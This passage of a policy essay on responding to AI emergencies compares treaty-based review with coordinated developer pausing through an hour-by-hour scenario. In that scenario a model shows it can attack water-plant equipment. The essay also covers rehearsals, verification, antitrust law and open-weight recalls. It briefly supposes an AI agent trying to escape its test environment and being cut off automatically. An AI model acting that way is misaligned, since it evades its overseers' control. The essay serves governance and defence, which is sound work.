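| Hour 0 | Stalls: the next official test is three weeks away, and the treaty outline has no duty to report a company's own results before then. | The company stops training and internal use. |
| Hour 2 | The company volunteers the result to the American institute. | The company tells its London rival what the model can do, but not how. |
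| Hour 6 | The institute's testers start to repeat the experiment. | Stalls: the London company's staff disagree about which of their projects count as related work. |
| Hour 24 | Stalls: the model succeeds in three of ten attempts. The testers are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, but cannot yet show that it is unacceptable. | The London company pauses one training run. The Shanghai company has heard nothing and carries on. |
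| Hour 48 | The testers decide that the risk is unacceptable. Stalls: the US government must enforce a pause but has no domestic law for doing so. | Stalls: the two companies have found a flaw in real equipment, but the agreement does not make anyone responsible for warning water plants. |
| Hour 72 | Congress has not acted. The British government wants to check the finding, but its testers have no access to the American model. | The companies consider new safeguards and will decide for themselves when to resume. |

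Under the treaty, nobody has made the developer pause the dangerous model after three days. Coordinated pausing stops the model immediately, because the developer can act on its own test without anyone's permission. Developers that signed the Paris Call have already promised to build the shutdown mechanisms that coordinated pausing would require. The treaty is slower, but it covers the Shanghai company and lets someone other than the developers decide whether to pause.

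An automatic pause and a review by the AI safety institutes would work better together than either would alone. A treaty could require a developer to pause for seven days as soon as its model failed an agreed test, and to report the result within 12 hours. The institutes would use the week to decide whether the pause should continue. If they cleared the model, the developer would have lost a week. Member states would have to pass the necessary laws before joining the treaty, so that the laws were in place before an alarm.

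The Call for Control would not reach hour 0, because nobody has defined the capability thresholds at which its signatories would meet.

### Rehearsing the response

A one-day exercise would reveal many of these gaps. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed how to prepare for AI emergencies at the Athens Roundtable, held in London. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account by the organiser, The Future Society, lists ideas that gathered notable support but is not a consensus document.

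Participants thought that many organisations have plans for responding to an incident but have never tested them. In aviation and nuclear power, rehearsals are compulsory and routine. An exercise based on the water plants would quickly show that nobody was responsible for phoning them. The Future Society recommended that governments adopt emergency powers with "explicit activation thresholds" and decide in advance who would lead. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to show that they could respond to an incident.

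The report also identified a mismatch between skill and authority. State institutes have some of the best testers, but many institutes rely on companies to volunteer access to their models, and companies might stop if the institutes could punish them. Regulators can impose penalties but often lack the technical knowledge to use that power well. The Future Society suggested keeping the two roles separate and creating a formal channel between them, so that an institute could report a failed test and a regulator could order the model's withdrawal.

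Another of its suggestions comes from finance. On American stock exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during most of the trading day stops all trading for 15 minutes. Everyone knows the trigger, the response and its duration in advance, so no official has to make a difficult decision under pressure. A developer could similarly set its systems to cut off an AI agent that tried to leave its test environment. Automatic responses suit events that a computer can detect reliably, but they would not help with the water-plant test, where experts first have to judge what three successes in ten mean.

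The experts did not settle whether a report should automatically lead to regulatory action or only add to the evidence. Automatic action makes sense for low-burden measures such as warning operators. If every report also led to a withdrawal, companies would have a strong reason not to report.

### Verification, antitrust law, open models and states outside

A government that pauses its own companies will want proof that others have done the same. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, and Scholefield and colleagues list several ways to track them. They rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by satellite and infrared images of data centres, inspections, and devices built into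 the chips. They also note that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit a site when a member suspects a violation.

This is a good answer for a pause of several months but a much weaker one for the first week, because customs records can show who bought chips last year but not what a data centre is doing now. A heat image might show that the data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. A short emergency pause would need inspectors or monitoring equipment already in place.

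Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to coordinated pausing, since an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. The Future Society recommended safe harbours so that companies could share details of incidents, near misses and remedies without breaking competition law. That would protect the sharing of information, but not necessarily a joint pause that followed. Legislators could solve this by requiring the pause, so that companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement. The safe harbours should still exclude discussion of prices and customers, and the pause should have an end date, or companies could use a safety alarm to protect their profits.

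A recall order cannot retrieve every copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. If the Commission ordered a recall, platforms such as Hugging Face could remove their copies, but thousands of users might still have the model on their own computers. The main protection therefore has to come before publication, from testing that assumes somebody will remove the safeguards. After publication, governments can slow the spread of new copies and concentrate on protecting the targets. For the water plants, that would mean repairing the control software everywhere, which would also protect them from attacks using other models. A dangerous biological capability would be much harder to deal with, because people cannot be made immune to a pathogen as quickly as software can be updated.

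States outside an agreement could continue the work that its members had paused. Scholefield and colleagues describe one possible response, proposed by Robert Trager and others. An international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This could put real pressure on a small country that hoped to attract developers. It probably would not persuade the United States to join, because members would be cutting themselves off from most of the world's best models. Sharing the benefits of AI might attract some countries, but the United States has the least to gain from that.

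Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after the Chernobyl explosion, which supports this view. But a convention written after an AI disaster would come too late to help with that disaster. The sensible course is to draft the rules now, practise them with willing countries, and have a tested text ready if the United States or China changes its mind.

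### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. By then, the governments that signed the Call for Control will have had nine months to work out what their proposed institution would do. They could bring a list of round-the-clock contact points, a rule that any member can call an emergency meeting within 12 hours, and the results of a joint exercise. The governments could do all three without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be before they act, and without waiting for the United States or China.
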